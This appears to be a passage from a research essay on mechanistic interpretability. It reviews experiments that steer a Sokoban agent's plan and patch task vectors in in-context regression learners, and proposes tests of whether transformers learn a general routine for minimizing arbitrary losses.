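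To test whether the agent uses the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. By default, the agent took the short route. They added the classifier's "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and a direction vector that pointed the agent or the box towards the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size instead.

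| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely from draw to draw, but the classifier's vectors did much better in every layer. The agent evidently forms a plan and acts on it, and someone can rewrite that plan from outside.

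In Wentworth's terms, the edit blocked or replaced subgoals but left the outermost goal unchanged, since the agent still had to put every box on a target. The researchers also designed the levels by hand (25 of each type, with rotated and mirrored copies) and repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the agent had no chance to revert to its old plan.

### Edits to in-context learners

Experimenters can run the same kind of test on in-context learners by using task vectors. A task vector is a pattern of activations that summarizes which task the examples in a prompt represent. An experimenter can take the vector from one prompt, put it into another, and check whether the predictions switch to the first prompt's task.

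*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that such vectors form in transformers trained from scratch on linear regression, but remain noisy unless a special training method encourages them. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) averages activations over many prompts into one representation of a task and uses it as the replacement. Its synthetic tasks include sparse linear functions, where a network that can tell which coefficients are nonzero has fewer unknowns to fit. In both papers, the vector carries information about the function.

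*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports the most precise edit of this kind. Each training task has its own vector, and the researchers replace the task part of the network's activations with a randomly weighted average of these vectors. The outputs move towards the predictions implied by the same mixture of tasks. In the experiment scored by root-mean-square error, the gap between the outputs and those predictions fell from 2.8 to 1.1. In another experiment, the edit failed when the researchers assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks, so the individual vectors matter, not just the space they span.

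This method controls a trained in-context learner, but only by changing which of the known tasks it infers from the prompt. Every setting is a blend of tasks from training, so the method has no setting for a new task or a new loss. There seems to be no published edit that makes an in-context regression model minimize a different loss.

### A loss that training left out

The most direct experiment would train one transformer on several losses, with the loss described in each prompt, and then test it on a description of a loss that training never used. The description could list the slope of the loss at a range of errors, since an unfamiliar name would give the network no information about the loss. A general routine could look up each residual in the list and use the slope it finds as the multiplier in the gradient step. Attention is well suited to this lookup, with the residual as the query,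 the listed errors as keys and the slopes as values.

The data must contain noise or outliers, since otherwise every loss has the same answer. The earlier example with the labels 0, 0 and 9 at the same input works well:

| Loss | Used in training? | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | yes | 0 |
| Squared error | yes | 3 |
| Largest error | yes | 4.5 |
| Error to the power 1.5 | no | 1.8 |
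| Absolute error, with predictions that are too low costing nine times as much | no | 9 |

If the network has a routine that accepts any loss, it should answer 1.8 and 9. If it chooses among stored routines (algorithm selection), it should answer with one of the trained values, probably the one for the most similar loss.

The main confound is that a network could average its stored answers for absolute and squared error and return 1.5, which is close enough to 1.8 to pass for a rough solution. The lopsided loss is a better test because no average of 0, 3 and 4.5 can reach 9. But the training prompts must also include answers that large. Otherwise the network might fail because its outputs level off outside the training range, as Naim and colleagues observed, and the failure would not show whether it can minimize the lopsided loss.

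Failure after training on only three losses would also prove little, because transformers trained on too few regression functions memorize them, and the same may be true of losses. The experiment should increase the number of training losses step by step and hold out a whole family, such as every lopsided loss. If the training set included losses very similar to the held-out one, the transformer could again solve it by blending.

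Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The quadratic-programming networks of Tire and colleagues come closest, but they only ever met quadratic objectives.

### The cost of reaching a new loss

A network that fails on a new loss might still need only a small change to succeed. Rohin Shah and colleagues offer a way to measure this in their work on goal misgeneralization. They count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning can be better prompts or further training on a small amount of data.

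For regression, the experimenter would take a network trained on squared error and continue training it on prompts whose correct answers minimize absolute error. They would then compare the number of prompts it needs to reach a given accuracy with the number an untrained network of the same design needs. A second measurement would limit how many weights may change. This would quantify how much of a circuit someone can alter before it becomes a different circuit, a question raised in the forum discussion. The network must include softmax or ReLU components, because absolute error requires them.

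The amount of tuning a trained network needs may not distinguish the general reading from the narrow one. A general optimizer should need little tuning, but a network with squared error hard-coded should also need fairly little. It would have to change only the multiplier in the gradient step, whereas an untrained network would have to learn the whole routine.

Tuning the network to one new loss after another would help distinguish between these explanations. If each additional loss takes about the same amount of training, the network is probably storing another multiplier each time. If the training needed shrinks until describing a new loss in the prompt is enough, the network has acquired a general routine. Retesting the earlier losses after each round would also show whether the network can still minimize them. The networks that Rød and colleagues trained on linear and then quadratic functions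 became worse at linear ones, which suggests that tuning can overwrite a routine instead of redirecting it.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a network can be capable of a task that none of its current circuits performs. A network that learns to minimize absolute error from a hundred prompts would easily meet the definition, even if its weights encoded only squared error when tuning began.

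There seems to be no published measurement of how much training it takes to redirect a trained network to a new loss. Von Oswald and colleagues reused a trained network on a small scale by tuning a separator token, but they did so for a change of format. They compared the tuned network with least squares, which shows how good it was but not how much training the reuse saved.

### One component for several losses

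The remaining test is whether a network that already handles several losses uses shared components for them. The experimenter could disable one component at a time and measure performance on each loss. If the network uses one general routine, disabling the part that computes the multiplier should worsen performance on all of the losses. If each loss has its own routine, there should be a component whose removal worsens performance on absolute error but not on squared error.

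A more specific check is to run the same examples under two descriptions of the loss and copy the activations that carry the description from one run to the other. If the network has a shared routine, its answer for the labels 0, 0 and 9 should change from 3 to 0, while the later layers work as before.

Gibson and colleagues did a similar swap in their networks trained on Markov chains, combining the task vector from one sequence with the current state from another so that the two pointed to different chains. The results suggest that a single late component uses the vector to make predictions for many chains. Nobody appears to have tried the same swap with losses.

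Sharing is ambiguous for the same reason easy tuning was. A network with three hard-coded losses would also share everything between them except the multiplier, so disabling an attention head could damage all three. The test therefore has to isolate the multiplier. Even there, one component could hold several unrelated formulas. One goal can also depend on many components, as the 11 cheese channels show, so counting components doesn't reveal the number of routines.

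An experimenter could partly avoid this problem by replacing the description of the loss with the average of the activations for absolute and squared error. If the network feeds this average into a shared gradient step, it should minimize the average of the two losses, and the best prediction for the labels 0, 0 and 9 is then $17/6 \approx 2.83$. If it runs two separate routines and mixes their outputs, it should predict 1.5, halfway between the median, 0, and the mean, 3. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* already makes this kind of average for tasks.

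An answer of 2.83 would still not establish a general routine, because a circuit with three stored multipliers and three switches, like the one described earlier, would give the same answer. That circuit would also take little tuning, but it would have no multiplier for the lopsided loss, so it could not answer 9.
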